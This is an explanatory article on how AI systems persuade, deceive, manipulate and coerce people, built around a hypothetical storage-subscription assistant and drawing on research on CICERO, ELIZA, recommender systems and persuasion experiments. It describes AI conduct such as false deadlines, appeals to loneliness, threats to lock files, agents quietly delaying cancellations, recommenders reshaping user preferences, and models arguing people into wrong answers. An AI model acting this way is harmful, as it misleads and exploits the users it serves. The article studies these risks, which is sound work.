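# Persuasion, deception and coercion by AI systems, and how people understand their relationship with AI

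## What do persuasion, deception and coercion mean when an AI system does them?

Researchers in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law study how AI systems that converse in ordinary language change what people believe, feel or do. The change may be welcome, as when a chatbot talks a smoker into quitting. It may also come about through a falsehood, an appeal to a weakness or a threat. Researchers and lawmakers need to tell these cases apart, but the terms they use come from older work on how people treat one another and need some adjustment to fit AI systems.

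Most of these systems run on a language model, an AI system trained on text that produces replies in ordinary language. It produces them one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model scores every possible next token based on the text so far. A selection rule then takes the top-scoring token or draws one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be drawn. The chosen token is added to the text, and the process repeats. After the model has learned from text, developers train it further, which shapes how it behaves towards users. This stage is called post-training. Developers often have people rate replies, then adjust the model towards the replies that raters approve. An agent is an AI system that also takes actions, such as sending email or running code. A chatbot that only replies can mislead someone, but a system generally has to be an agent to carry out a threat.

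### One question, four answers

Suppose a user pays for online storage, chats with the provider's assistant most evenings, and one day asks it whether to cancel the subscription.

The assistant might accurately tell the user what they pay, what rival services charge and how long moving the files would take, then conclude that staying is cheaper. This is persuasion, which means changing what someone believes or does through communication. It is rational persuasion because it relies on reasons the user can inspect and reject. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines rational persuasion similarly, as supplying relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.

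Or the assistant might tell the user that their current price ends at midnight, when there is no such deadline. This is deception, which means causing someone to hold a false belief in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, in this case a renewed subscription. True statements can also deceive. The cost comparison is deceptive if it leaves out a free plan that would suit this user, even though every figure in it is right. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tries to keep a traveller off a plane by recounting recent crashes that really happened.

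If the user has mentioned living alone, the assistant could ask who will be there to talk to in the evenings once the account closes. The question need not contain anything false, but it is manipulation, meaning influence that exploits a bias, emotion or weakness and so bypasses or degrades the person's own judgement. El-Sayed and colleagues class deception as a special case of manipulation, and the false deadline does play on the fear of losing a bargain. It is still useful to distinguish the two, because a fact-checker could show that the deadline is false but would find nothing false in the appeal to loneliness.

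Finally, the assistant could say that it will lock the user's files if the user cancels. Coercion is getting someone to act by a threat that leaves no acceptable alternative. Oddly, the user's judgement works perfectly well here. As Carroll and colleagues point out, the victim of coercion makes a rational choice of the only option left. (A true notice that the provider deletes closed accounts after thirty days looks more like a warning than a threat, a line that philosophers draw in several ways.)

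Real conversations mix these kinds of influence. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client about their body. The labels therefore suit single replies, or even single sentences, better than whole conversations, and any count of "manipulative conversations" depends on how much manipulation a conversation must contain to be counted.

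### Must manipulation be hidden, and must it do harm?

The definition of manipulation above leaves out secrecy, which many researchers would include. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence a person's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how the person decides. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface meant to expose manipulative tactics to users, also defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user cannot see. Including secrecy gives a clear way to separate manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which Carroll and colleagues spell out. Influence is persuasion if the person knows about it and assents, coercion if the person knows and does not assent, and manipulation if the person does not know.

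The appeal to loneliness is a problem for this rule because the user may see what the assistant is doing and still feel the pull. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, describes similar cases. A father tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, and she cancels the trip. A marketing expert nearing thirty knows why she keeps seeing adverts for baby products online, but still begins to doubt her plan not to have children. Both women had an acceptable alternative, so coercion seems the wrong word. Klenk also gives an argument that doesn't rely on intuitions about cases. If manipulation has to be hidden, then a salesman's appeal to a car buyer's pride stops being manipulation once the buyer notices it, although the salesman has done nothing different. Whether the appeal counted as manipulation would depend on how alert the buyer was, and the natural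 policy would be to educate the public and leave the salesman alone.

Someone who thinks manipulation requires secrecy could say that only the influencer's intention must be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) gives the counterexample of a teenager who nags for a new phone and hides neither the nagging nor its purpose. Counterexamples like this seem decisive against secrecy as a requirement, but it can still serve as a warning sign. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats it as a good proxy that sometimes backfires. Secrecy is also hard to measure with AI. Users may be wrong about what a system was doing, and asking them whether it changed their behaviour may itself push them towards saying yes. They may also not know how the system was trained, how it makes decisions, or that a system is operating at all, and nobody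 has settled which kind of ignorance counts.

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish between harm caused by the outcome of influence and harm caused by the process, which makes the dispute over harm easier to resolve. If the appeal to loneliness keeps the user in a storage plan that happens to be the cheapest available, the outcome is fine, but the process still wrongs the user to some extent because they didn't reach the decision through their own reasoning. A sound process can also lead to harm. For example, an adviser may use good reasons to persuade someone to cook a child a nutritious meal when neither of them knows that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

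*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measures process harm and outcome harm separately. It uses a count of the model's manipulative cues as a proxy for process harm, and changes in people's beliefs and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm. On the paper's account, manipulation always causes process harm, but it causes outcome harm only if it succeeds and the change goes against the person's interests. The prohibition in Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act covers only practices that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. An appeal to loneliness that costs one user a few euros a month would presumably fall outside it, though Akbulut and colleagues note that small harms of this sort may add up to a large one across a society.

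Not all philosophers accept that the process is always harmful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a man who manipulates a friend into sticking to her decision to leave an abusive partner. Many would say that he was justified but that an honest method would have been better. This fits the idea that manipulation involves a process harm, which a good outcome can outweigh. But the entry also covers the philosopher Shlomo Cohen, who counts much everyday tact as manipulation and denies that manipulation is even typically bad.

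### Deceiving without settled intentions

In ordinary speech, deceiving someone means misleading them on purpose. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives this as the standard philosophical view, under which a person who misleads by accident has not deceived anyone. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) applies the requirement to language models, defining deception as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. Applying this definition to the midnight deadline requires knowing whether the model considers the deadline false and whether it attempts anything at all, and there is no agreed way to find out. The same model may also write as a scrupulous adviser or a pushy salesman depending on its instructions, so it may have no stable intention.

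Functional definitions of deception look at patterns of behaviour, so they can be applied without a theory of the system's mind. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. "Systematic" excludes stray errors. "In pursuit of" means that the false beliefs are regularly related to some result that figured in the system's training or operation, such as winning a game or pleasing a user; the system need not have a conscious goal. The paper's best-known case is CICERO, which Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances, and tried to make honest. In one game, playing France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England to defend it, then told Germany that it was ready to attack. Some researchers hold that a language model only plays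 roles. Park and colleagues reply that the risk is then that it will take up deceptive roles.

Other functional definitions differ on what counts as deception. In a survey by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), also titled *AI Deception*, a message is deceptive when the receiver forms a belief that doesn't match the sender's own, acts reasonably on that belief, and by acting brings the sender an actual or potential benefit. The benefit condition excludes hallucination, which is content that a model makes up or gets wrong with nothing to gain. Tarsney's *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024) defines deception without reference to the system's goals. A statement deceives if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions (roughly, with all the relevant information and enough time to think), and it manipulates if it leads them away from the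 choices they would endorse under those conditions. Tarsney's test can be applied without access to the machine, but it is so broad that an innocent mistake about the renewal date would count as deceptive.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that a definition based on behaviour alone doesn't show why a system produced a falsehood. For example, a device could flip one coin to determine whether it trades on inside information and another to determine whether it admits doing so. It would trade and conceal the trade a quarter of the time, and a behavioural definition can label those runs deceitful even though the device did not choose concealment for its effect on anyone. Similarly, a person who reads out a misleading script on instruction leaves the listener with a false belief, but the scriptwriter devised the strategy.

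The midnight deadline could have several such origins. The provider may have written it into the assistant's instructions, or the model may have picked it up from sales copy in its training text. Post-training may have rewarded replies that kept customers from leaving. The model may even have scored the true date higher, and the random draw landed on "midnight" anyway.

Shkolnikov proposes a way of narrowing this down, using an AI system that trades stocks and then reports on its trades. Denying a real trade protects the system's gains, while admitting to a trade that never happened gains it nothing. If the model's scores favour only the profitable falsehood, that is evidence that the advantage of misleading people influences the choice. For the storage assistant, a similar test would compare users who are about to leave with users who have just renewed. A false deadline shown to both groups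 suggests a bad template, whereas one shown only to users about to leave suggests that its purpose is to keep them. Even then, the strategy might have come from the provider's instructions.

Shkolnikov is right that behaviour alone doesn't show which mechanism produced it, and accepts that Park and colleagues' definition is useful for classifying risks. The functional definition seems better for describing what AI systems do to their users, because the user loses the same money wherever the deadline came from. The origin matters for fixing the problem, because a provider can quickly delete a bad instruction but may need to retrain the model to remove a behaviour that post-training rewarded.

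### Four marks of AI manipulation

Manipulation raises the same difficulty about intention. Carroll and colleagues set out four features that any definition of manipulation by AI systems has to address (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and explain why each is hard to use, but they do not offer a single definition.

A system has an incentive for some behaviour if the behaviour raises its reward in training. Researchers can map this with a causal diagram. For the storage assistant, one arrow runs from its message to the user's belief about the deadline, another from that belief to the decision to stay, and a third from the decision to the reward. Whenever a path from the system's action to its reward passes through a person's mind, the system has an incentive to change that person's mind. Training on human ratings also creates such a path, because raters may approve of a wrong answer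 that sounds authoritative. An incentive doesn't guarantee manipulation, since training may never produce the manipulative behaviour. A model can also manipulate without such an incentive, by copying a manipulative pitch from a novel or a web page.

Intent is meant to separate a reliable pattern from an accident. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This definition does not depend on whether the system is conscious. One way to check for intent in this sense is to change the consequences of the behaviour and see whether the behaviour changes too. For example, one could test whether an assistant that uses false deadlines to keep customers stops producing them when they no longer work. There is no agreement on how to measure intent or how much of it should count,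 but a definition without it would also cover harmful behaviour that a system tried once, by chance, while exploring.

Measuring harm requires a baseline, which is an estimate of what the user would have believed or wanted without the assistant. People change their minds anyway, often for the better, and choosing a baseline involves judging which changes are good.

The requirement of intent is hardest to apply when a system learns by trial and error. Suppose the storage provider runs a program that tries different messages and keeps whichever one lowers cancellations. It might settle on the appeal to loneliness without anyone having planned it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several possible responses. One could drop the requirement of intent, keep it and deny that the program manipulates anyone, or say that the program manipulates in a looser sense. One could also look for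 carelessness, either in how the program works or in the designer who failed to guard against the result.

Klenk defines manipulation as a kind of carelessness, in which someone aims at an effect on a person while disregarding whether the method shows that person any reasons for it. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* describes a later version that replaces the aim with a function, so that a design can manipulate even if nobody intended it to. This fits the trial-and-error program well, which selects messages by cancellation rate alone, whether or not they contain any reasons. The drawback is that the definition is broad. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate small children in this sense, and suspects that it is often permissible.

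### The picture of the relationship

Each of the assistant's four replies can also affect the user's picture of the relationship, which outlasts the decision about the subscription. This picture consists of the user's beliefs about what the AI is, whose interests it serves, what it knows and can do, and who decides.

| Reply | Part of the picture at risk | What the user may come to believe |
| --- | --- | --- |
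| True cost comparison | None, if the user knows that the assistant works for the provider | That staying is cheaper |
| False deadline | What it knows and can do | That the assistant reports real facts about the account |
| Appeal to loneliness | What it is; whose interests it serves | That the assistant is a friend who would miss the user |
| Threat to lock the files | Who decides | That the assistant has the last word over the files |

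Deception can give users false beliefs about any part of their relationship with an AI system. A chatbot that claims to be human, for example, misleads the user about what it is. *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception* (2025), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, treats the belief that such systems are friends or therapists as a separate problem from fake content such as deepfakes. Appealing to a user's loneliness encourages that belief without stating it, so the user has no explicit claim to check.

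Coercion differs from the rest because the belief it produces may be true. If an assistant that makes a threat about a user's files is an agent that controls them, a user who concludes that the assistant is in charge is right about the relationship, but the relationship is bad and the user has lost authority. If the assistant is a chatbot with no such control, the threat is a bluff that works through a false belief about what the system can do, so the assistant has also deceived the user.

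## How do AI systems differ from earlier technologies that influence people?

Companies had ways of keeping customers long before they had language models. The storage provider could have posted a leaflet comparing its prices with those of its rivals. It could also have used dark patterns, which are interfaces that mislead or pressure users into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a cancel button buried three menus deep or a countdown timer beside an offer that never expires. A recommendation algorithm, which uses past behaviour to choose what each person sees, could have shown the user old family photographs just as they opened the account settings. A scripted chatbot, whose replies people wrote in advance, could have asked whether the user was sure. Machines were used to persuade, deceive and manipulate people before the assistant existed, so the difference must lie in how the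 assistant does these things.

In *Persuasive Computers*, Fogg (1998) warned against asking whether computers in general persuade better than video or print. An experiment can show that one program persuades people better than one pamphlet, but the result applies only to that pair, because the two differ in too many ways. Comparing one feature at a time partly avoids this problem.

| Feature | Print and television adverts | Dark patterns | Recommendation algorithms | Scripted chatbots | Systems built on a language model |
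| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replying to objections | No | Preset screens | No | If a rule fits | Yes |
| Composing new content | No | No | Selects from a catalogue | Rearranges stock phrases | Yes |
| Adapting to one person | To audiences | Seldom | Yes, from behaviour | To the latest message | Yes, from behaviour and conversation |
| Remembering | No | Seldom | Yes | Little | Within a conversation; longer if the provider stores it |
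| Presenting as a social partner | Through actors and mascots | Seldom | No | Yes | Yes |
| Acting in the world | No | Limits the options on a screen | Controls what appears on a screen | Preset actions | If it is an agent |
| Pursuing aims nobody wrote line by line | No | No | Learns its own means to a set target | No | Learns means and can plan new ones |

The columns overlap in practice, since one shopping site may use several of these technologies at once.

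### ELIZA and the social response to computers

Presenting as a social partner is the oldest of the conversational features. Between 1964 and 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* describes as the first chatbot. In *ELIZA* (1966), Weizenbaum explained the program's method by imagining a foreigner who hears "I am very unhappy these days" but understands only "I am". The foreigner can still seem sympathetic by asking how long the speaker has been very unhappy these days.

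ELIZA produces its replies by rule. It scans the user's sentence for keywords, gives priority to the highest-ranked one, and tries the templates attached to that keyword until one fits. The template that fits "It seems that you hate me" is any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". Its rule takes the words between "you" and "me" and builds "What makes you think I hate you". If ELIZA finds no keyword, it prints a remark with no content or a reply it made from an earlier sentence. The rules are in a script separate from the program, so people could also write scripts in Welsh and German. Every reply consists of stock phrases chosen by a scriptwriter and words typed by the user.

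Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the role of a psychotherapist because a therapist can plausibly seem to know nothing about the world. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes the therapist has a reason for asking, and so supplies the sense of being understood. Bruce Schneier's *The Coming AI Hackers* (Belfer Center, 2021) recounts how Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to ELIZA in private.

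In the 1990s the communication researchers Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people treat computers and other media much as they treat other people, a claim they called the media equation. In one experiment, a computer tutored and tested participants, who then rated its performance. They gave more favorable ratings when they answered on that same computer than when they answered on a different computer or on paper. Nass and colleagues concluded that people apply rules of politeness to machines, and called their approach "Computers Are Social Actors".

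The social response can also change what people do. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, found that users gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different computer. They also worked longer, did better work and felt happier. The study also found signs of retaliation against computers.

Whether people still respond this way is less clear. Heyselaar (2023) repeated the original study in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* and found that participants no longer treated a desktop computer as if it were human. Heyselaar suggests that the effect may hold only for emerging technology. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* summarises a revision of the theory, under which people who often use such systems may develop separate habits for them, in place of the habits they use with people. However,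 *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) reports that people's immediate feeling of agency when they told a computer to do something fitted the media equation.

*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) predicts that people also respond socially to language models, because the models are still new and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer could. That is a reasonable guess, but whether the response will last may depend on which reason is right. If novelty causes it, it should fade, as it apparently did for desktops, but there is no particular reason to expect it to fade if the cues cause it.

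### Whose intention does a persuasive machine carry out?

Fogg, who worked with Nass at Stanford, treated people's social responses to computers as one part of a wider subject, persuasive technology. He defined persuasion as an attempt to change people's behaviour, feelings or thoughts. An attempt requires an intention, so a rainstorm that makes people buy umbrellas does not persuade them. Fogg argued that machines have no intentions, so the intention behind a persuasive machine must come from a person. That person may be the designer, as with a video game meant to teach children healthy habits, or someone who gives the machine to another person, such as a mother who gives her son an electronic organiser in the hope that he will become tidier. It may also be the user, who buys a calorie counter to change their own eating.

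On this account, computers can persuade as tools, media or social actors. A heart-rate monitor that sounds an alarm during exercise is a tool. A museum exhibit that lets visitors make imaginary sexual choices and see how each affects their risk of HIV is a medium. A cartoon guide on a CD-ROM that praises children for eating vegetables is a social actor. A chatbot can fill all three roles within a few minutes. For example, it can work out a budget for a user in debt, describe life after the debt is gone, and congratulate the user on starting.

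In the later book *Persuasive Technology*, Fogg names interactivity as the advantage of computers over traditional media and lists six advantages over human persuaders: persistence, anonymity, the ability to handle huge amounts of data, use of many modes such as sound and video, the ability to scale, and presence almost everywhere. He also raises the ethical concern that a computer can affect a person's emotions but the person cannot affect the computer's. A customer can make a human salesperson feel ashamed, but nothing comparable restrains a program that keeps someone talking late into the night.

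The idea that a program inherits its designer's intentions works well when the designer chooses both the aim and the method, but less well when the designer sets only the aim, such as fewer cancellations, and the program finds the method.

### How clicks can train a system to steer its user

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018) analysed software of this second sort. The software chooses an action, such as which video to recommend. The user responds, by clicking or leaving, and the response both reveals something about the user and determines the software's reward. Then the cycle repeats. In their idealised account, the software picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility in the current situation *s*:

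EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s′* | *a*, *s*) × U(*a*, *s′*)

Here P is the estimated probability that the action leads to outcome *s′*, U is the value of that outcome to the software, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. If a click is worth 1 and every other outcome is worth 0, the expected utility is the estimated probability of a click.

Suppose the storage provider wants users to open its reminder emails, and lets a program choose between the subject lines "Compare your plan" and "Don't lose your memories". The program first sends each to a thousand users, and 4% click on the comparison and 6% on the warning. It then mostly sends the warning, but still tries the comparison occasionally in case the rates change. Next it groups users by their habits. Those who look through old photographs late at night click on the warning 12% of the time, so the program starts sending it to them at midnight. It stores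 only a click rate for that message, group and hour, and has no record of whether the users felt afraid or lonely.

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman classify the ways such software can raise its reward by how they affect the user's choice. In trading, both sides gain, as when a hotel site asks whether price or location matters more and then finds a suitable room. Nudging relies on the user's biases and mental shortcuts, for instance by preselecting an option or showing what friends are doing, and may or may not benefit the user. Deception, such as clickbait, gives the user a false idea of what an option offers. Coercion removes options or attaches conditions to them, as with a promotional video that the user can't skip.

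This classification groups trading and nudging together as persuasion, so its category of persuasion is broader than rational persuasion and includes some manipulation. Its category of coercion is also broader than usual, because it includes unskippable videos, which threaten no one and which viewers can normally just leave. Still, the classification shows, as a list of tactics would not, that the same program with the same reward can trade with one user and exploit another, and that the number of clicks may be the same in both cases.

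Clicks may not show what people want. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman describe an experiment by Hensinger and colleagues (2012) in which an algorithm learned what makes news appealing from the titles and short descriptions of popular and unpopular articles. When it ranked 33 news outlets by their appeal to the BBC's audience, the *Daily Mirror*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Sun* ranked above the BBC. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman also cite data in which people used Facebook for an average of 59 minutes a day and 64 per cent of users regretted their use. One explanation is that the software learns what people cannot resist. Another possible explanation for the news result is that BBC readers value accuracy, which a title does not reveal.

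The user is learning too, and may come to want more of whatever the software keeps showing. A program that considers only the next click may change someone's tastes as a side effect, but one that counts clicks over months can get more of them by changing those tastes. Evans and Kasirzadeh tested this possibility in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), using a simulated media service and Q-learning, a standard method by which a program learns the long-run value of each action through trial and error. The program learned to make recommendations that shifted the simulated users' preferences.

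The simulation shows that an ordinary algorithm can find the strategy, though simulated users have only the psychology their programmers gave them. Evidence from real populations is mixed. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman discuss a study by Boxell and colleagues (2017), which found that political polarisation in the United States had grown most among the groups least likely to use the internet and social media, so feeds are very unlikely to have been the main cause in those groups.

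One remark in their analysis is now out of date. In 2018 people could not hold a proper conversation with this kind of software, so it had to infer what they wanted from their clicks. A user can now tell an assistant, "I keep watching these videos and I wish I didn't," which no record of clicks would have revealed. A system working for the user could act on that wish, but a system rewarded for viewing time could use the same weakness to keep the user watching.

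### Agents that people fail to notice

People are usually quick to see agents around them, even in moving shapes, but Crook argues in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* that they can fail to recognise AI systems as agents. Crook divides agency, the capacity to act in pursuit of goals, into eight dimensions and scores a video recommender trained to maximise watch time. The recommender scores well on goal-directedness and structural coherence, meaning that its parts work together, and fairly well on learning and flexibility. It scores lower on autonomy, because it acts only when a user arrives, and on coordinating its actions over time. It has almost no embodiment and no ability to reflect on its goals.

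The argument depends on a distinction between recognising an agent and negotiating one. People recognise agents automatically, from cues such as a body, self-propelled movement and steady pursuit of a goal. Negotiating an agent means continuing to achieve one's own goals while dealing with it. A runner who meets a growling stray dog recognises it as an agent and negotiates it by changing route. But some of the traits that make an agent hard to negotiate, such as fast learning and flexible behaviour, are not visible. A recommender system has many of these traits but few of the cues people use to recognise agents, so its users are less careful than they would be with a pushy salesman.

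This is dangerous only if the system is adversarial. Crook calls a system adversarial towards a person if it acts as though it were maximising a score that depends on the person acting against their higher-order goals, the ones they have chosen on reflection. A system can meet this definition without anyone intending it to. For example, a recommender whose score rises with another hour of viewing is adversarial towards someone who has decided to sleep more.

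Crook then sets four conditions for blaming a harm on this mismatch:

- The person suffers harm from acting against their higher-order goals.
- The system behaves as if it gains from their doing so.
- The harm would have been absent or milder without the system's goal-directedness, learning and similar abilities.
- The harm would have been absent or milder if the person had recognised the system as an agent.

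Digital addiction is the test case for these conditions. Many users say they spend longer on these platforms than they would like, advertising revenue depends on their attention, and studies link recommender systems to excessive viewing. This evidence gives decent support to the first three conditions, although a link in survey data could also arise because heavy viewers see more recommendations. The fourth condition is largely untested. Crook cites experiments in which people reacted differently to a system depending on how researchers described it, but calls this evidence only suggestive.

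The recommender also complicates the argument because it scores highly on steady pursuit of a goal, which is one of the cues for recognising agents. The argument can still hold if this cue depends on users seeing the pursuit, since a list of videos gives them little sign that the videos were chosen to keep them watching for another hour.

The argument applies better to feeds than to chatbots. A chatbot talks, answers to a name and may remember last week's conversation, so people seem more likely to overestimate how much of an agent it is than to underestimate it. Crook accepts that both errors occur and regards them as two ways of misjudging the same unfamiliar thing. Both can occur together with the storage assistant. The user may misjudge the agent's interests, seeing a friendly companion and missing that the system gains from renewals, which they need to know when they negotiate.

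### A difference in kind or only in degree?

Many people who study influence would say that none of this is new. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) states that AI amplifies the reach and effectiveness of persuasion and marketing techniques that already existed. There is good evidence that the techniques are older. In Affective Design's *An Interview with Dr. BJ Fogg*, from the "Web 2.0" era, Fogg described "persuasion profiles". A bookshop's website could record that one customer buys whatever is new and another buys what a friend recommends, then use the approach that suits each customer next time. Companies told Fogg that they stored such data only in aggregate, but he did not believe them. In studies by Matz and colleagues (2017), which reached 3.5 million people, adverts matched to a person's level of extraversion or openness drew up to 40 per cent more clicks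 and up to 50 per cent more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones.

Earlier technologies could already adapt to one person and remember information, so neither ability distinguishes AI systems from them. Presenting as a social partner isn't new either, because ELIZA did it with a few pages of rules. Recommendation algorithms can also exploit a weakness that nobody at the company running them had identified.

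Unlike earlier technologies, an AI assistant can compose a reply to an objection that nobody foresaw. Suppose a user wants to close a storage account because they shared it with a sister who has died. A leaflet or a timer cannot respond. A recommendation algorithm can only choose another item from its catalogue, and ELIZA might have asked to hear more about the family. The assistant can offer condolences, ask which photographs of the sister are in the account, and use them to argue for renewal. If the user says that this feels wrong, it can apologise and try something else. No amount of extra data would let a recommendation algorithm do that, so among technologies this looks like a difference in kind.

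Schneier writes that the hacking of society by AI systems is a difference in kind, but also that persuasion by an AI is not fundamentally more damaging than persuasion by a person, only faster and larger in scale. His Belfer Center essay compares adverts, which broadcast one message in bulk, with con games, which one person crafts for another, and expects AI to blend the two. An AI assistant's advantage over a con artist is one of degree, since it costs less, doesn't tire and can talk to a million people at once. But unlike an advert, it can also tailor what it says to each person. Whether AI persuasion seems different in kind or only in degree therefore depends partly on whether it is compared with adverts or with con artists.

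A regulator can read an ordinary advert, which is the same for everybody who sees it. Only the user may ever see a chat assistant's sales appeal, and the next customer will get a different one. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) suggests that advertising inside chat assistants may be a qualitatively different form of commercial influence, and notes that it is hard to audit without access to the system's objectives, constraints and logs. Major companies are already experimenting with sponsored content in AI products. Experiments are needed to establish whether it sells more than ordinary adverts do.

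AI systems' ability to act in the world is only partly new. Automated systems have long blocked payments and locked accounts, but under rules that someone wrote. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) describes agents that analyse novel situations and take previously undefined actions to reach a goal. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) explain why people build them this way with the example of a driverless taxi, which would be useless if the passenger had to specify every turn. They say that, for now, people mostly set the end goal, and the system forms the sub-goals and plans.

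A storage assistant that is also an agent could therefore both argue against cancelling and handle the cancellation. It might find that asking for one more confirmation, or waiting until after the renewal date, keeps more customers than any argument does. Schneier insists that humans design and pay for all such systems, and want them to manipulate people for a particular purpose. The provider does want to keep its customers, but whereas a designer chooses to hide a cancel button, the assistant might delay a cancellation without anyone having told it to.

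## How persuasive are AI systems compared with people and with adverts?

A storage assistant that can answer any objection has an obvious advantage over a leaflet, but a less obvious one over a good salesperson, who can answer objections too. Researchers have tested this by having AI systems and people argue for the same conclusions with different members of the public, then comparing how much each changed their views. In experiments up to early 2025, AI systems and people were about equally persuasive on average. In more recent experiments, AI was clearly more persuasive, even than champion debaters, although most of the effect fades within months.

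### Measuring a persuasive effect

Many of these experiments ask people how much they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, have them talk with a persuader, and then ask again. Suppose 200 people rate the statement "Cities should ban petrol cars from their centres", and their average is 45. Half of them then chat with an AI that argues for the ban, and their average rises to 57. The other half chat with an AI about gardening, and theirs rises to 47. The first group moved by 12 points, but the second moved by 2 without hearing any argument, perhaps because answering the question once had made people think about it. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups afterwards:

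57 − 47 = 10 percentage points

In practice the two groups seldom start from exactly the same average, so researchers also adjust for what each person answered beforehand.

An effect of 10 points is an average, not the share of people who changed sides. It could mean that 20 people out of 100 moved by 50 points and the other 80 didn't move. The measure also doesn't take into account whether the persuader told the truth, so a sound argument and a convincing lie can have the same effect.

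Researchers also report two other numbers in points, and both are easy to confuse with this one. The first is the AI's lead over a human persuader. If a human persuader brings a third group to 53, the human's effect is 6 points and the AI's lead is 4. The second is the gap between groups persuaded in opposite directions. If one AI argues for the ban, another argues against it, and each moves its group by 10 points, the gap is 20. A study that reports this gap will therefore seem to show an effect about twice as large as one that compares an AI persuader with a neutral chat.

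### Early experiments found no consistent winner

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, had each participant debate either another person or OpenAI's language model GPT-4 in a short online debate. The published version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), reports on 900 participants, whom the researchers randomly assigned to one of twelve conditions. The conditions varied the opponent, whether the opponent received sociodemographic data about the participant, and how strongly people hold opinions on the topic.

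GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than the human 64.4% of the time, excluding cases in which they were equally persuasive. The abstract also gives this result as an 81.2% increase in the odds of higher agreement, which sounds much larger. The two figures match because 64.4 wins for every 35.6 losses gives odds of about 1.81 to 1, compared with 1 to 1 for evenly matched opponents. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, runs from a 26% to a 160.7% increase in the odds, or from about 56 to 72 wins in a hundred. Without personal data, GPT-4 still did slightly better than people in the working paper, but the difference could easily have been chance.

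The people in those debates had no financial reason to win. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the human persuaders did. Participants took a ten-question quiz, with two possible answers to each question, and earned money for correct answers. Most had a partner who tried to talk them into one of the answers. The partner was either a person, who earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

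Quiz takers chose an answer 67.5% of the time when Claude argued for it, and 59.9% of the time when the human did. Both figures overstate the persuasion, since quiz takers would often have chosen the same answer anyway. Accuracy is more informative because it can be compared with the accuracy of a group who took the quiz alone.

| Who the quiz taker talked to | Correct answers | Change from taking the quiz alone |
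| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 70.2% | |
| Claude, arguing for the right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 points |
| A person, arguing for the right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 points |
| Claude, arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 points |
| A person, arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 points |

Claude was thus about twice as good as paid humans at leading people to wrong answers. But its compliance rate, which started about 13 points above the human rate on the first question, fell by about a point with each further question, while the human rate stayed flat. The fall came mainly from the questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers confidently resisted one of these attempts, their compliance with Claude dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. Resisting a human's attempt made no such difference. Liu and colleagues infer that people learned to discount the AI's arguments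 once they had seen that it was unreliable. If so, a single conversation overstates how well an AI can deceive someone it talks to regularly.

The result also depended on the model. In a follow-up, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 had a compliance rate only 3.2 percentage points higher than that of human persuaders, a difference that could be due to chance. It was clearly more persuasive than people when arguing for wrong answers. This comparison is weaker because the follow-up had no human persuaders, so the human figures come from the first experiment.

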